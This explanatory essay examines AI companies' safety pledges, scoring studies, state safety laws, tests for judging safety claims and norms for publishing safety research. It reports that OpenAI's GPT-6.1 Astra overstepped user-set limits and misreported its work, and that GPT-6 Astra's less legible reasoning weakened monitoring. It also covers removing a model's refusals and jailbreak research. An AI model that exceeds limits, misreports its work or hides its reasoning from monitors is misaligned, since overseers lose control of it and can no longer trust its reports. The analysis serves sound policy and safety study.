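Holden Karnofsky, who works at Anthropic, defended the change in a personal post, *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*. He points out that Anthropic could always revise the policy, and that earlier versions warned it might drop key commitments if other developers weren't following similar ones. He concedes that people could easily have thought Anthropic was making commitments it couldn't back out of, or "binding ourselves to the mast", as he puts it.

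The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit concerned with large-scale technological risks, grades AI companies on safety. Its *AI Safety Index* (2026) reports that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta have all weakened or withdrawn pledges to pause unilaterally. The index's reviewers call this moving the goalposts, and the index recommends that Anthropic reverse its change. Stuart Russell, a Berkeley computer scientist and one of the reviewers, said that companies now plan to release systems "even if it's demonstrably unsafe to do so".

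Russell's complaint about the old commitment is sound, though his remark goes further than Anthropic's text, since the company still says it will take safeguards of its own. Anthropic's hardest promise was the one that set it apart, and the company withdrew it while it was still largely untested. The warning in the small print makes the change honest, but it also means that the pledge was always a weaker signal than its admirers believed. Unlike OpenAI with its 20% commitment, Anthropic published the new text beside its reasons, so outsiders could see exactly what it had given up. *Anthropic Kept Every Promise It Could Afford*, a Tech Trenches article, sums up the record fairly well in its title. As the filters show, such a promise can still improve safety when keeping it is only moderately burdensome. When Anthropic postponed its next flagship's training in November 2026, it was acting on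 a new decision rather than the old pledge.

### Keeping score

Two companies' stories can't show how the industry behaves, so several groups have scored many companies on the same questions. The most detailed study covers the eight voluntary commitments that the White House obtained from 15 companies in 2023 and from Apple in 2024. The commitments included testing models for dangerous abilities, sharing information about risks, protecting model weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) from theft, and researching harms to society.

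Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, broke the commitments into 30 yes-or-no indicators. They searched each company's own publications up to the end of 2024 and gave a point for each indicator with enough evidence. Two researchers independently scored all 480 combinations of company and indicator. They agreed on 75.6%, and the whole team settled the rest by discussion.

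The average score was 53%. OpenAI came first with 83.3% and Apple last with 13.3%. The six members of the Frontier Model Forum, an industry association, averaged 74.4%, while the other ten companies averaged 40.7%. Companies did worst on protecting model weights, averaging about 17%, and 11 of the 16 scored zero. All 16 reported what their models can do, which also promotes the models. Only OpenAI and Anthropic met the standard for sharing information with the government.

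A company could score zero without breaking its word, because most of the commitments didn't require it to publish anything, and it may have good reason to keep its security measures secret. A point is also weak evidence that a company kept its word. Many companies scored full marks for labelling AI-generated pictures and sound because they made no models that produce them. Meta earned the child protection point by partnering with child safety organisations, although encryption on its platforms prevents the detection of child abuse material. Wang and colleagues chose to credit such steps even when a company's other conduct worked against them.

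OpenAI's score shows how much a search of public documents can miss. OpenAI earned the point for advancing safety research in the year it dissolved its Superalignment team. It did not get the point for empowering its trust and safety teams, but those teams mainly deal with misuse of products. The search could find the papers OpenAI had published, but it could not show that OpenAI's researchers had asked for chips and not received them.

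The Future of Life Institute relies more on judgement. For its latest index, from July 2026, it gathered public documents and companies' survey answers until 3 June. Seven experts then graded nine companies in six areas, using 37 indicators and choosing their own weights, and the institute averaged their grades. Anthropic got the highest overall grade, a C+, while xAI, DeepSeek and Mistral failed. Grades were lowest in existential safety, where no company scored above a D+.

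| Company | White House commitments, evidence to end of 2024 | Safety index, evidence to June 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 83.3% | C (2.28 out of 4.3) |
| Anthropic | 80.0% | C+ (2.66) |
| Google (Google DeepMind in the index) | 76.7% | C (2.01) |
| Meta | 66.7% | D+ (1.32) |

The companies rank in nearly the same order in both columns, but 83% sounds much better than a C. The researchers who scored the White House commitments checked whether a company had documented a minimum step, while the institute's experts judged whether its efforts were good enough, which depends on how dangerous they think AI is. In 2023 the institute called for a six-month pause in AI training, and one of the seven experts founded Encode, the advocacy group that criticised Anthropic's draft federal bill. The institute also keeps individual grades confidential, so readers can't tell how far the experts disagreed.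 The index is more useful for comparing companies, or one company over time, than for deciding whether any of them is safe.

A third set of promises dates from a summit in Seoul in May 2024. Sixteen companies, later 20, promised to publish safety frameworks by February 2025. They also promised not to develop or deploy a model if they couldn't keep its risks below limits they had set. Anyone can check whether a company has published a framework. METR, which keeps a list, had counted 12 by the end of 2025, leaving eight signatories without one. In July 2026 the Future of Life Institute was still asking two signatories, Mistral and Z.ai, to publish full frameworks. The promise to hold back risky models matters more but is much harder to check. All four companies that the institute criticises for weakening their pause pledges had signed it.

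The first companies to sign the White House commitments scored 69.0% on average, compared with 44.6% for those that signed two months later. Signing early might have changed how they worked, but Wang and colleagues think it more likely that their existing practices already fitted the commitments better. The scores can't show what a company would have done without its promise. To estimate a promise's effect, researchers would need records from before it was made and a similar company that never made one.

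Scores can still discourage companies from breaking promises by threatening their reputations, which is partly why the institute publishes its index. Wang and colleagues recommend that future commitments include a specific goal, the evidence that would prove it was met, and a requirement that companies report on it, for example after six months.

### The White House accord of September 2026

On 29 September 2026 President Trump and the leaders of six companies signed a one-page agreement called the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. ABP Live's *Trump’s ‘Super Intelligence’ AI Accord* names the signatories as Sundar Pichai of Google, Dario Amodei of Anthropic, Mark Zuckerberg of Meta, Greg Brockman of OpenAI, Jensen Huang of the chipmaker Nvidia and Elon Musk of xAI. Business Standard's *US AI accord* describes four layers of control:

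1. Each company monitors its models during training and deployment, particularly for cyber, biological and chemical dangers, and makes sure they don't break into other systems.
2. An internal team checks that these controls work and gets faults repaired.
3. An independent outside auditor or evaluator checks them too.
4. An independent committee of the company's board receives both sets of reports and makes sure that the company fixes the problems.

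The accord is voluntary. Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, reports that it creates no new regulatory requirements and that Trump called it "morally binding". The companies agreed to meet regularly to develop standards, but the accord doesn't appoint a common auditor or prescribe a testing method. Its text allows for later laws.

The accord improves on the 2023 commitments in one respect, because an auditor with access to a company's systems can see things that never appear in public documents. But the auditor's findings go to the company's board. If they stay there, customers and regulators won't know whether the company kept its commitments. A company that wanted its signature to be credible evidence of its commitment could publish the auditor's conclusions, including the bad ones, and let someone else choose the auditor.

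### How a safety claim becomes a legal liability

Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) observes that voluntary safety commitments began to weaken before governments had built a lasting replacement. Three American states have since passed laws that can penalize companies over their safety statements or published safety frameworks.

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, applies to developers of the largest models. The California Legislature's *Business and Professions Code section 22757.12* forbids them to make a "materially false or misleading statement" about catastrophic risk from their models or how they manage it. The law uses the same threshold of deaths, injuries and damage for a catastrophic risk as Anthropic's draft federal bill. Developers with over $500 million in yearly revenue must also publish a safety framework and may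 not mislead people about whether they follow it. The law firm DLA Piper (2025) explains that the ban doesn't cover statements that were reasonable and made in good faith.

This slightly changes the costly-signal calculation, because a company can now lose more from a false claim than the reputation the claim earned. According to the California Assembly's analysis of the bill, legislators added the good-faith exception and cut the maximum fine, which had been $10 million. The maximum is now $1 million per violation, which Anthropic takes in about every six and a half minutes at its late 2026 rate of revenue. A lawsuit might hurt a company more than the fine, because the state's lawyers could demand internal documents.

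The law also makes violations easier to detect by protecting employees who report dangers. Covered employees can sue over retaliation and recover their legal fees, according to Wilson Sonsini, another law firm. Such protection would have been useful to OpenAI's staff in 2024.

SB 53 lets California's attorney general take a company to court over safety commitments that would previously have been only promises. In an early dispute, in February 2026, the Midas Project, a watchdog group, accused OpenAI of violating the law by releasing a coding model that OpenAI had classed as a high cybersecurity risk without safeguards that the company's own framework required. OpenAI replied, according to Fortune, that the framework's wording was ambiguous, that it required those safeguards only for models that could also act autonomously for long periods, and that the company had complied with the law. No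 public enforcement case seems to have followed, and the ambiguity would help OpenAI if one did.

A commenter on *What SB 53, California's new AI law, does* objected that if a company can be held liable for what it says about catastrophic risk, its safest course is to say nothing. Large developers have less room to stay silent because they must publish a framework, but that duty doesn't oblige an executive to answer a journalist's question frankly. Companies could also respond by promising less. Anthropic, for instance, meets its legal duties through a separate document, the Frontier Compliance Framework, while the more ambitious goals in its roadmap are explicitly nonbinding. California's ban on misleading statements applies beyond the compliance document, but a company doesn't violate it merely by missing a goal it said it might miss.

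New York's RAISE Act and Illinois' SB 315 both take effect on 1 January 2027. The Illinois law closely follows the definitions, thresholds and structure of California's law and New York's amended act (Davis Wright Tremaine, *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law*, 2026). It adds a yearly audit by an independent third party, which supporters had failed to keep in the other two laws (MultiState, *State AI Safety Laws Expand as Illinois Adopts Third-Party Oversight*). Fines are up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones (Latham & Watkins, *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI*, 2026).

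| | California (SB 53) | New York (RAISE Act) | Illinois (SB 315) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Takes effect | January 2026 | January 2027 | January 2027 |
| Independent audit | Not required | Not required | Yearly, from January 2028 at the earliest |
| Who can seek fines | Attorney general | Attorney general | Attorney general |

The auditor in Illinois will check whether a company meets the law's requirements for its framework, including whether it follows that framework. A company with modest promises could therefore pass more easily than one with ambitious promises. A company can also change its promises, as long as it publishes any material change, with a justification, within 30 days (Skadden, *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law*, 2026). Anthropic did roughly that when it abandoned its pause commitment, so a similar retreat would probably be legal.

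A company that lied about the present would have fared worse under these laws. If a large developer said today that its safety team was getting 20% of its chips when the true figure was 2%, and presented this as part of how it manages catastrophic risk, California could sue. A promise about the next four years is harder to challenge, because the state would probably have to show that the company never meant to keep it.

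In *Trust but Verify*, a Carnegie Endowment report on putting California's SB 53 into practice, Singer, Ziosi and colleagues (2026) describe the law as a way to gather evidence for later policy. The law relies on companies to design their own precautions and gives government bodies the means to check their claims. They say California still needs to strengthen its system for evaluating models and make sure companies report enough about serious incidents. Congress could also interrupt this evidence gathering if it passed the federal draft that Anthropic circulated, which would replace state rules on disclosure and audits.

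Under existing law, the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) can pursue a company for deceptive safety claims if they are likely to mislead reasonable customers about something that affects their choices. It doesn't have to prove that the company intended to deceive. On 30 September 2026 an FTC official confirmed to Reuters that the commission was investigating Anthropic, OpenAI and other AI developers. Axios reported that the inquiry concerned AI safety and had begun before OpenAI disclosed its agents' attack on Hugging Face. The inquiry may end without a case.

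Facebook's history shows how expensive FTC enforcement can become for a company. The FTC accused Facebook of breaking its privacy promises, and in 2012 finalised a settlement that required it to stop misleading users but imposed no fine. In 2019, after the FTC concluded that Facebook had violated the settlement, the company agreed to pay $5 billion, about 9% of its revenue for the previous year. A penalty of that size could outweigh the value of a false reputation, but it came seven years after the settlement, and an AI developer could release many generations of models in that time.

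## Tests for judging a piece of safety work

The new state laws cover only the largest developers and only some of their statements, so customers, funders and journalists mostly have to judge safety work for themselves. Six tests can help, two about acceleration and four about reputation. A project can do well on one group and badly on the other.

### Does the work speed up the race?

The safety-gain test is whether the work makes a model safer than greater capability alone would have made it. Suppose a company trains a model to admit when it doesn't know something. Its honesty score rises from 60 to 75 while its science and mathematics scores stay the same, so the training passes. But if a larger model without that training scores 74 for honesty, the company would have got nearly the same result by waiting for its next model.

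A passing result can be misleading, because a benchmark that is independent of capability may not measure safety either. Comparing a model's scores before and after the work also can't assess research that doesn't change a model, such as Anthropic's research on induction heads.

The replacement test is whether others would soon have produced the same capability gain. Good evidence would be a rival's paper or internal plan that predates the work. Outsiders rarely see internal plans, and researchers who judge their own project have a motive to believe that a rival was close. They may also forget to discount the safety benefit, which the rival might have produced too.

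### Does the company deserve the credit?

The cost test is whether the company gave up something that a careless company would have kept. A company passes if it loses sales by postponing a product it was ready to sell. It can cheat by presenting a delay it needed anyway as a sacrifice. The test also undervalues cheap precautions, since a filter that costs almost nothing may prevent more harm than an expensive one.

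The decision test is whether the company did something different because of the work. The best evidence is a plan from before the results and a changed plan from afterwards. But worthwhile testing can also leave plans unchanged. If a safety team tests ten models and finds nine of them safe, those nine releases rightly go ahead as planned. A company can show that a bad result would have mattered by writing down, before it runs the test, the limit beyond which it would change its plans.

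Safety work passes the checking test if people with no stake in the company can repeat it or try to prove it wrong. A company can make its work appear to pass by inviting friendly reviewers or by giving reviewers only two days with the model. The work can also fail for a good reason, if the company withholds evidence that would help attackers.

The bad-news test is whether the company publishes findings that hurt it. Outsiders see only what the company publishes, so one that finds 20 faults and publishes the five mildest will look more candid than one that finds three and publishes two. Readers could tell the two apart if companies published a list of their tests before running them. Some bad news also helps to advertise the product, such as a finding that a model is dangerously capable.

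### A threshold for funding

*A Pigouvian Matchmaker Mechanism for De-escalating the AGI Race* (Kapelko, 2026) turns the safety-gain test into a rule for handing out grants. A Pigouvian tax charges people for the harm they do to others. Kapelko imagines an independent organisation, the matchmaker, that arranges deals between AI companies to share chips, data and discoveries. These deals benefit the companies but also bring deployment nearer. The matchmaker would charge a fee equal to the expected harm from that acceleration and spend the money on alignment research. Companies would join voluntarily because arranging the deals on their own would cost them more than the fee.

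The purpose is to close the Suicide Region, a term Kapelko borrows from an earlier model. In this region, companies race to deploy even though the expected result, counting a possible disaster, is a loss. Better safety research shrinks the region by making a disaster less likely.

The plan fails if too many of the grants pay for work that improves capabilities. Kapelko writes ρ for the capabilities correlation of the funded work, the measure that Ren and colleagues introduced, and treats it as the share of the money that leaks into capabilities. If the matchmaker spends *F* a year, safety research wins the race when

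*F* × [*A*(1 − ρ) − *B*ρ] > *C*

*A* is larger when money buys safety progress efficiently and when deployment is further off. *B* is larger when leaked money speeds up capabilities a lot and when much safety work remains. *C* depends on how fast capabilities would grow anyway. If the bracket is zero or negative, no amount of money is enough, so the condition is

ρ < *A* / (*A* + *B*)

For example, if *A* is 1 and *B* is 3, the threshold is 25%. At a correlation of 10% the bracket is 0.6. At 20% it is 0.2, so the matchmaker needs three times as much money as at 10%. At 30% it is −0.2, and a bigger budget makes things worse. The matchmaker would therefore fund only projects whose measured correlation is under a limit set somewhat below the threshold.

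Kapelko assumes that deals keep arriving at some minimum rate, that the fee and the return on safety spending stay fixed, and that the company that comes second gets something but less than half of the prize. Kapelko also treats today's level of safety research as if it had always been in place. In a stricter version, where safety progress has to accumulate, quadrupling the money only halves the time that safety research needs but quadruples the leak. Beyond some point, extra money in this version backfires at any correlation above zero.

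The hardest assumption to accept in Kapelko's model is that a benchmark's correlation with capabilities equals the leak, meaning the share of safety spending that speeds up capabilities. Ren and colleagues compared the scores of existing models, so a correlation of 30% doesn't show that 30% of the money spent on the problem speeds up capabilities. Many of their correlations were also negative, which Kapelko's model doesn't allow. Interpretability projects often have no benchmark to correlate, and Kapelko concedes that some of them will always have a leak.

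Kapelko replies that today's funders don't measure the leak at all, so even a rough ceiling would be an improvement. That is reasonable for a fund that only gives grants, but the matchmaker also arranges deals that hasten deployment, and if its grants leak too, nothing offsets those deals. Kapelko gives no figure for the threshold because several of the quantities it depends on, such as the damage from a disaster, have no accepted estimate.

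### Trying to prove a safety claim wrong

*Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research* (Navaie, 2026) proposes a code that would make the checking and bad-news tests routine. Its central idea, taken from the philosophy of science, is that a claim becomes credible by passing severe tests, which it would probably fail if it were false.

Suppose a company says its filter blocks every dangerous request, but it actually misses one in a hundred. A reviewer who tries 50 dangerous requests has only a 39% chance of finding a miss, so they will probably not discover that the claim is false. Trying 500 raises the chance to over 99%. But even 500 requests are a weak test if real attackers use tricks the reviewer didn't try. Navaie therefore wants independent teams to do hostile testing, and more attention to the 0.1% of cases a model fails than to the 99.9% it passes.

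The code has eight principles, including reporting failures along with successes, claiming no more than the evidence supports, and keeping a list of what remains unknown. The requirements are stricter when the stakes are higher. Someone with an early idea mainly has to label it as conjecture, while a company that uses a result to justify deploying a model has to follow all eight principles unless it documents an exception.

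Navaie accepts that some evidence is too dangerous or commercially sensitive to publish. In such cases, researchers could remove sensitive details, share the material only with vetted checkers, or release it later. A committee with at least one independent safety reviewer would have to approve the restriction, sign a public record of it and set a date or condition for reconsidering it. Outsiders could challenge the decision before a committee on which at least half the members were new. An independent team would also try to refute important claims chosen by lottery. This is meant to discourage superficial compliance and prevent companies from steering the checkers towards their safest results.

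In a pilot study of ten alignment papers, Navaie found none that cited an independent replication, outside audit or external attack on its main claim. Nine of the ten discussed their limitations. One person scored the papers, and the sample is so small that the true share with independent checks could be as high as 28%. Navaie also scored eight well-known papers, including the 2017 experiments with human feedback and the InstructGPT paper, from 0 to 2 on each principle. All eight got 0 for full reporting and for listing unknowns. Navaie writes that independent verification also scored near zero everywhere, but the published scores for it average between 0.75 and 1 in three of the four research areas.

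A high score under the code wouldn't certify that a system is safe. Navaie also says that nobody yet knows whether papers with higher scores hold up better. Companies that follow the code on their own would bear costs that their rivals avoid, so Navaie wants conferences, funders and regulators to require it.

### Three cases from 2026

In April 2026, Anthropic offered Claude Mythos Preview to selected partners instead of releasing it publicly. In September, OpenAI reported that the reasoning of its new flagship, GPT-6 Astra, had become harder to monitor. Later that month, it shelved the successor, GPT-6.1 Astra.

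| Test | Restricting Mythos Preview | Shelving GPT-6.1 Astra | Reporting on GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safety gain | Pass, if partners fix flaws before attackers find them | Pass | Pass, as a measurement |
| Replacement | No direct capability gain | No direct capability gain | No direct capability gain |
| Cost | Uncertain | Partial | Uncertain |
| Decision | Probable pass | Pass | Uncertain |
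| Checking | Partial | Fail | Partial |
| Bad news | Uncertain | Partial | Pass |

The acceleration tests are fairly easy to apply here because none of the three actions made a model more capable, but the reputation tests are harder. In both sets of OpenAI's measurements, the models got better at their work and worse on the safety property, so the safety measurements were clearly not another measure of capability.

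### Claude Mythos Preview

Anthropic said the model could find and exploit software flaws better than all but the most skilled people. Anthropic's partners included Apple, Google and Microsoft, and over 40 other organisations that maintain important software also got access. Hindustan Times' *Project Glasswing aims to secure the world’s software, and Anthropic’s mythology* reports that Anthropic promised up to $100 million in usage credits. After that, participants would pay $25 per million tokens (words or parts of words) of input and $125 per million tokens of output.

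On the favourable reading, Anthropic gave up public sales so that defenders could repair their software first. Alex Stamos, a former security chief at Facebook, warned that freely downloadable models might match these abilities within months, so even a short head start could be useful. On the cynical reading, which Parmy Olson shares in a Straits Times column, the talk of danger was a sales pitch before a share listing. The restriction made the model seem exclusive, and the credits introduced large customers to an expensive product. The credits also cost Anthropic less than their face value, because it pays only for the computing.

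Outsiders could check some of the claims. Maintainers of the OpenBSD operating system can confirm that the 27-year-old flaw the model reportedly found is real, but that doesn't show how much people helped the model find it. The security expert Heidy Khlaaf raised this objection, according to Financial Express' *Claude Mythos overhyped?*, and also complained that there was no independent comparison with other models. The AI critic Gary Marcus agreed that the announcement looked overhyped but praised Anthropic's restraint.

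In June Anthropic invited about 150 more organisations to its Claude Mythos preview. Engadget's *Anthropic expands its Claude Mythos preview to more partners* quotes the company's promise to keep the model from the public until it had "highly robust safeguards". Soon afterwards Anthropic released Claude Fable 5, which *‘Releasing a model this capable comes with risks’* (Barlow, 2026) describes as a public model of the same class with extensive safety controls. Two months is long enough to build safeguards or run a publicity campaign, so the timing fits either explanation.

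An independent comparison could establish whether Anthropic exaggerated the danger, but a real danger can still be good publicity. Deciding between the two readings of the restriction requires knowing whether Anthropic was ready to sell the model to everyone in April. If its internal plans included a launch date and enough chips, the restriction cost it sales, but it gave up very little if it couldn't have served the public anyway.

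### GPT-6.1 Astra

OpenAI had planned to release GPT-6.1 Astra in October. According to Digital Trends' *OpenAI pulls the plug on GPT-6.1 Astra launch*, the model was better than its predecessor at finishing complex tasks, but it was worse at staying within the limits users set and gave less reliable accounts of what it had done. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said the model "didn't quite meet the bar".

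OpenAI's decision to shelve GPT-6.1 Astra may show that safety tests stopped a profitable launch. The decision came just before OpenAI's developer conference, on the day Anthropic released a competing model. But the model may also have been a bad product. Few businesses want an agent that exceeds its instructions and misreports its work, so even a careless company might have held it back. OpenAI also had political reasons to look cautious. Asianet Newsable's *OpenAI Shelves Next-Gen ‘GPT-6.1 Astra’ Over Safety Failures* notes that a Senate hearing on rogue AI agents was due that week and that Florida's attorney general was asking a court to stop OpenAI from deploying new models without outside safety checks. However, telling a newspaper that its model deceives users could also have hurt OpenAI at the hearing.

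The delay was short. OpenAI kept the underlying model for further training and released GPT-6.2 Astra on 17 November. Bloomberg's *OpenAI Unveils New Astra AI Model After Scrapping Prior Release* (2026) reports that OpenAI promoted it as its most capable model for complex professional work. If GPT-6.2 replaced GPT-6.1, OpenAI lost two to seven weeks of sales of a better model, while the older Astra stayed on the market. The press accounts of the decision describe the faults without giving failure rates, and they rely on OpenAI's own tests.

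We can tell what determined the timing of the release by comparing the two models' scores on the same tests of deception and obedience to limits. If GPT-6.2 met a standard that OpenAI had set in advance and GPT-6.1 had missed, OpenAI based the release on the tests. If both models had similar faults, it based the timing on something else.

### The report on GPT-6 Astra's reasoning

Many models write out their reasoning before they answer, and developers read it, often with the help of other models, to catch misbehaviour. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026), published on the day of Astra's release, states that this monitoring worked less well on Astra than on the previous model, GPT-5.6 Sol. It also states that Astra behaved better, with roughly half as many flags for serious misbehaviour in a simulation of more than 54,000 internal tasks. The weaker monitoring makes the lower count harder to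 interpret, because a company that can see less of a model's reasoning may also miss more of its misbehaviour.

On the favourable reading, OpenAI published a damaging fact about its most important product on the day customers were deciding whether to use it. According to Gizmodo's *OpenAI Says Humans Need to Be Able to Monitor How AI Thinks*, its researchers had also contributed to a 2025 paper that called monitoring how AI thinks valuable but "fragile", so readers could hold the company to its own standard.

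The cynical reading is that press coverage had already alarmed critics by the time the safety report came out, so silence would have looked bad. Kahn (2026), in *Safety experts warn novel design of OpenAI’s Astra model...*, explains that The Information had revealed part of Astra's design earlier that week. The design saves computing power by letting the model do some of its reasoning without writing it out. Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, replied that the company had limited its use to keep the reasoning readable, and that monitoring might get harder for reasons unrelated to the design.

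OpenAI could hardly have run such extensive tests in three days, so it had probably measured the decline before The Information's story came out. Outsiders don't know whether it had also decided to publish the result by then. Drafts of the safety report from before the story would show whether it had, and so which of the two readings is right.

Even if OpenAI chose to be frank, it is unclear whether it passes the decision test. It released Astra despite the finding, but it also extended its monitoring for misbehaviour to all outside use in which the model operates tools, which it says takes significant computing power. In the safety report, OpenAI describes this monitoring as an extra layer of protection and doesn't say that the finding prompted it.

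### Where the tests conflict

Outsiders need to know how Astra's design works to check whether it makes the model harder to monitor, and Pachocki promised to share more. But a full explanation would also help rivals build models that are cheaper and perhaps even less readable. Kahn cites studies in which similar designs matched ordinary ones with 50% to 90% less computing power. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, worries that other companies will take the approach further even if OpenAI doesn't. Publishing a model's complete reasoning causes a similar problem, because competitors can train their own models to imitate it.

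Navaie's option of sharing evidence only with vetted checkers would reduce the conflict. The public would then have to trust the checkers, so it matters who chooses them and whether they are allowed to publish unwelcome conclusions.

Publicity makes the cost test harder to apply. If a delay loses a company $300 million in sales but the praise brings in contracts worth $350 million, a company that didn't care about safety would delay too. If the praise is worth only $100 million, the company has sacrificed $200 million. Outsiders can sometimes estimate the lost sales but rarely the value of the praise. A delay that the company never announced, and that came to light years later in court documents, would be more convincing evidence of sincerity, but nobody outside the company could check it until then.

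The decision and bad-news tests can also conflict. If every worrying result cancels a launch, staff who want the launch have a reason to run fewer tests or describe the results mildly. A company that never stops a launch over a result can publish everything without putting its launches at risk. Publishing a limit before testing would make a bad result harder to explain away, though the company could still choose an easy test.

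## Norms for publishing and sharing safety research

After finishing a study, a safety team has to decide who gets to read it. Publishing it lets other researchers check the result and build on it, but also lets rivals use the result to build stronger models and attackers use it to bypass safeguards.

Suppose a university team discovers a small group of units that controls whether a language model refuses dangerous requests. Developers could use the discovery to make safeguards harder to remove, but anyone who has downloaded a model could use it to turn off refusals. The team also notices that a tenth of the model's other units do almost nothing, so developers could leave them out and run the model more cheaply.

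### What publication does for rivals

In *Strategic Implications of Openness in AI Development* (2017), Bostrom distinguishes between openness about source code, science, data, safety techniques, capabilities and an organisation's goals. He thinks openness about safety techniques and goals is plausibly good for both present and future people, but that openness about code and science, and possibly about capabilities, could narrow the gaps between competitors in the AI race.

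His main concern is how far ahead the leading developer is. A developer with a comfortable lead can adopt a safety method that delays it or limits its model's performance and still stay ahead. Suppose the leader is eight months ahead and needs six months for extra safety tests. If the finding about idle units saves the runner-up three months and the leader already knew it, the lead shrinks to five months and the runner-up catches up before the leader finishes its tests. If the finding saves both three months, the leader still has time for the tests, but dangerous models arrive sooner.

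The effect also depends on who adopts the policy. Bostrom thinks a single developer would probably speed up progress by choosing to publish more, especially if it published theory. A rule that made every developer publish could speed progress up or slow it down, because companies might invest less in ideas they had to share. Living people may also gain from faster progress that future generations would consider too risky. However, openness makes it less likely that a small group will monopolise AI. Krakovna (2016, *Clopen AI*) says that safety researchers disagree about openness and that many people justifiably fear such a concentration of power.

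Under Bostrom's analysis, the team should publish its finding about the refusal units and be careful with the one about the idle units. But both come from the same experiment, so a reader who repeats it may notice the idle units too.

### What publication does for attackers

Shevlane and Dafoe (2020), in *The Offense-Defense Balance of Scientific Knowledge*, consider people who would misuse a result. They identify five variables:

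- whether attackers would get the knowledge anyway
- whether attackers could understand and apply it
- how many more people would look for a defence if they read about the problem
- whether a good defence exists
- how easily the defence would reach everyone who needs it

Suppose ten groups want to strip refusals from models. Four will discover the refusal units on their own. Of the other six, three are skilled enough to use a published paper, so publication raises the number of capable attackers from four to seven. It also raises the chance that someone finds a defence in time from 20% to 60%.

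If 90% of systems would adopt the defence, an average of 82% of systems stay exposed when the team doesn't publish and 46% when it does. Multiplying the number of attackers by the exposed share gives 3.28 without publication and 3.22 with it, so publishing is slightly safer. If only half the systems would adopt the defence, the figures are 3.6 without publication and 4.9 with it, so publishing increases the danger by more than a third.

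Shevlane and Dafoe warn AI researchers against simply copying the norms of computer security, where a software maker can often fix a flaw and send out the repair. A company can quickly update a model that runs on its own servers, but nobody can recall copies that people have downloaded. Some misuse of AI, such as convincing fake text, also exploits the way people behave, which a software patch can't fix.

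### Norms that organisations have tried

OpenAI tried to give defenders time with GPT-2, the language model it announced in February 2019. It feared people would use the model for fake news, impersonation and spam, so it first released only the smallest of four versions. It released larger ones in May and August, and the full version, with 1.5 billion parameters, in November. By then, Cornell researchers had found that people rated the full version's text only slightly more credible than the next largest version's (6.91 against 6.72 out of 10). OpenAI had also built a detector that caught about 95% of the full version's text, and it reported no strong evidence of misuse.

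Two Brown University graduate students used about $50,000 of computing to make their own copy of GPT-2, which they released in August, before OpenAI released the full model. OpenAI's caution therefore delayed public access to such a model by about six months. The lack of visible harm doesn't show that the delay was unnecessary, because GPT-2 may have been too weak to interest many attackers.

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that worked on the theory of aligning very capable AI, adopted a much stricter norm in 2018. It kept new results private unless it explicitly decided to release them, usually because it expected a particular safety benefit. MIRI worried that some of its ideas would advance capabilities, and thought its researchers would work more freely if they didn't have to consider at every step whether an idea was safe to share. In December 2020 it announced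 that the research had largely failed and that its leaders were no longer hopeful enough about it to make it their main effort. Because the results were private, outsiders couldn't judge whether the ideas had been dangerous or learn from the failure.

Few employers could copy MIRI's restrictions on publishing. Bostrom points out that AI researchers, especially talented young ones, prefer organisations that let them publish, because publishing shows other employers what they can do.

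The Partnership on AI, a nonprofit whose members include technology companies and advocacy groups, took a milder approach in *Managing the Risks of AI Research* (2021). It recommended that researchers discuss the possible harms of their work in their papers, that research leaders consider those harms earlier in a project, and that conferences consider them in peer review. In 2020, NeurIPS, a large conference, had already required authors to write about the broader impacts of their work, but it replaced the requirement with a checklist a year later. Such norms may make authors think about harms, but they don't restrict who can read the finished paper.

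*Should We Publish Mechanistic Interpretability Research?* (2023), by Marius Hobbhahn and Lawrence Chan, concludes that researchers should decide case by case, weighing how much a finding helps alignment against how easily others could use it to advance capabilities. It recommends publishing findings with little capabilities potential widely and showing the others to a few trusted people and organisations first. Researchers may find it hard to tell which kind they have. For example, the use of Anthropic's work on induction heads for capabilities became clear only later. The proposal is also voluntary, and a trusted circle could easily leave out newcomers who would have spotted a mistake.

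In *Core Views on AI Safety* (2023), Anthropic said that it generally doesn't publish capabilities research, because it doesn't want to speed up progress. It also said that it had trained the first version of Claude in spring 2022 and used it for safety research before releasing it, by which time other public models had nearly caught up. Withholding capabilities research probably kept some useful methods from rivals, but a company that cared only about profit would keep them secret too. Delaying Claude was more costly, but Anthropic has since released some of the most capable models available.

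In April 2025 the Financial Times reported, citing current and former researchers, that Google DeepMind had introduced stricter reviews and a six-month embargo on "strategic" papers about generative AI. The stated concern was competition. Six months is long enough to protect a product launch, and it can take outsiders about that long to copy a model, as it did with GPT-2.

### Methods that make a model obey

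Someone could also use the refusal units to make a model refuse more. A government, for example, could make a chatbot decline questions about a massacre as firmly as it declines questions about bombs. For this reason, Ball and Hackemann (2026), in *Position: The Alignment Community is Unintentionally Building a Censor's Toolkit*, describe alignment methods as dual-use, meaning that the methods enforce whatever values the person in charge chooses.

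Developers can shape a model at three stages. Filtering the training data has the deepest effect, since a model can't repeat what it never learned, but it takes a lot of money and expertise. Training the model afterwards on people's preferences or written principles costs less, but skilled users can sometimes bypass this training. Hidden instructions and filters around the finished model are cheap and easy to change, though their effect is superficial.

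Ball and Hackemann report that China's internet regulator requires developers to prepare 20,000 to 70,000 test questions and 5,000 to 10,000 prompts that a model must decline. About half of those prompts concern political ideology and criticism of the Communist Party. Ordinary refusal tests work in much the same way but cover different topics. Companies can also control what a model says without a government requiring it. Elon Musk publicly promised to "fix" answers he disliked from Grok, xAI's model, and its tone soon changed.

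All alignment suppresses some answers, so Ball and Hackemann define misuse narrowly. They count a use as misuse if it violates internationally recognised human rights, or if it serves a few powerful people at the expense of users who can't see or challenge the decisions.

Withholding a new paper would probably change little in most cases, because censors already manage with existing methods. The concern is harder to dismiss for research on jailbreaks, since a trick that gets bomb-making instructions out of one model may get an honest account of the Tiananmen Square massacre out of another. A defence that blocks the trick would then help censors suppress the account as well as protect the public from the instructions.

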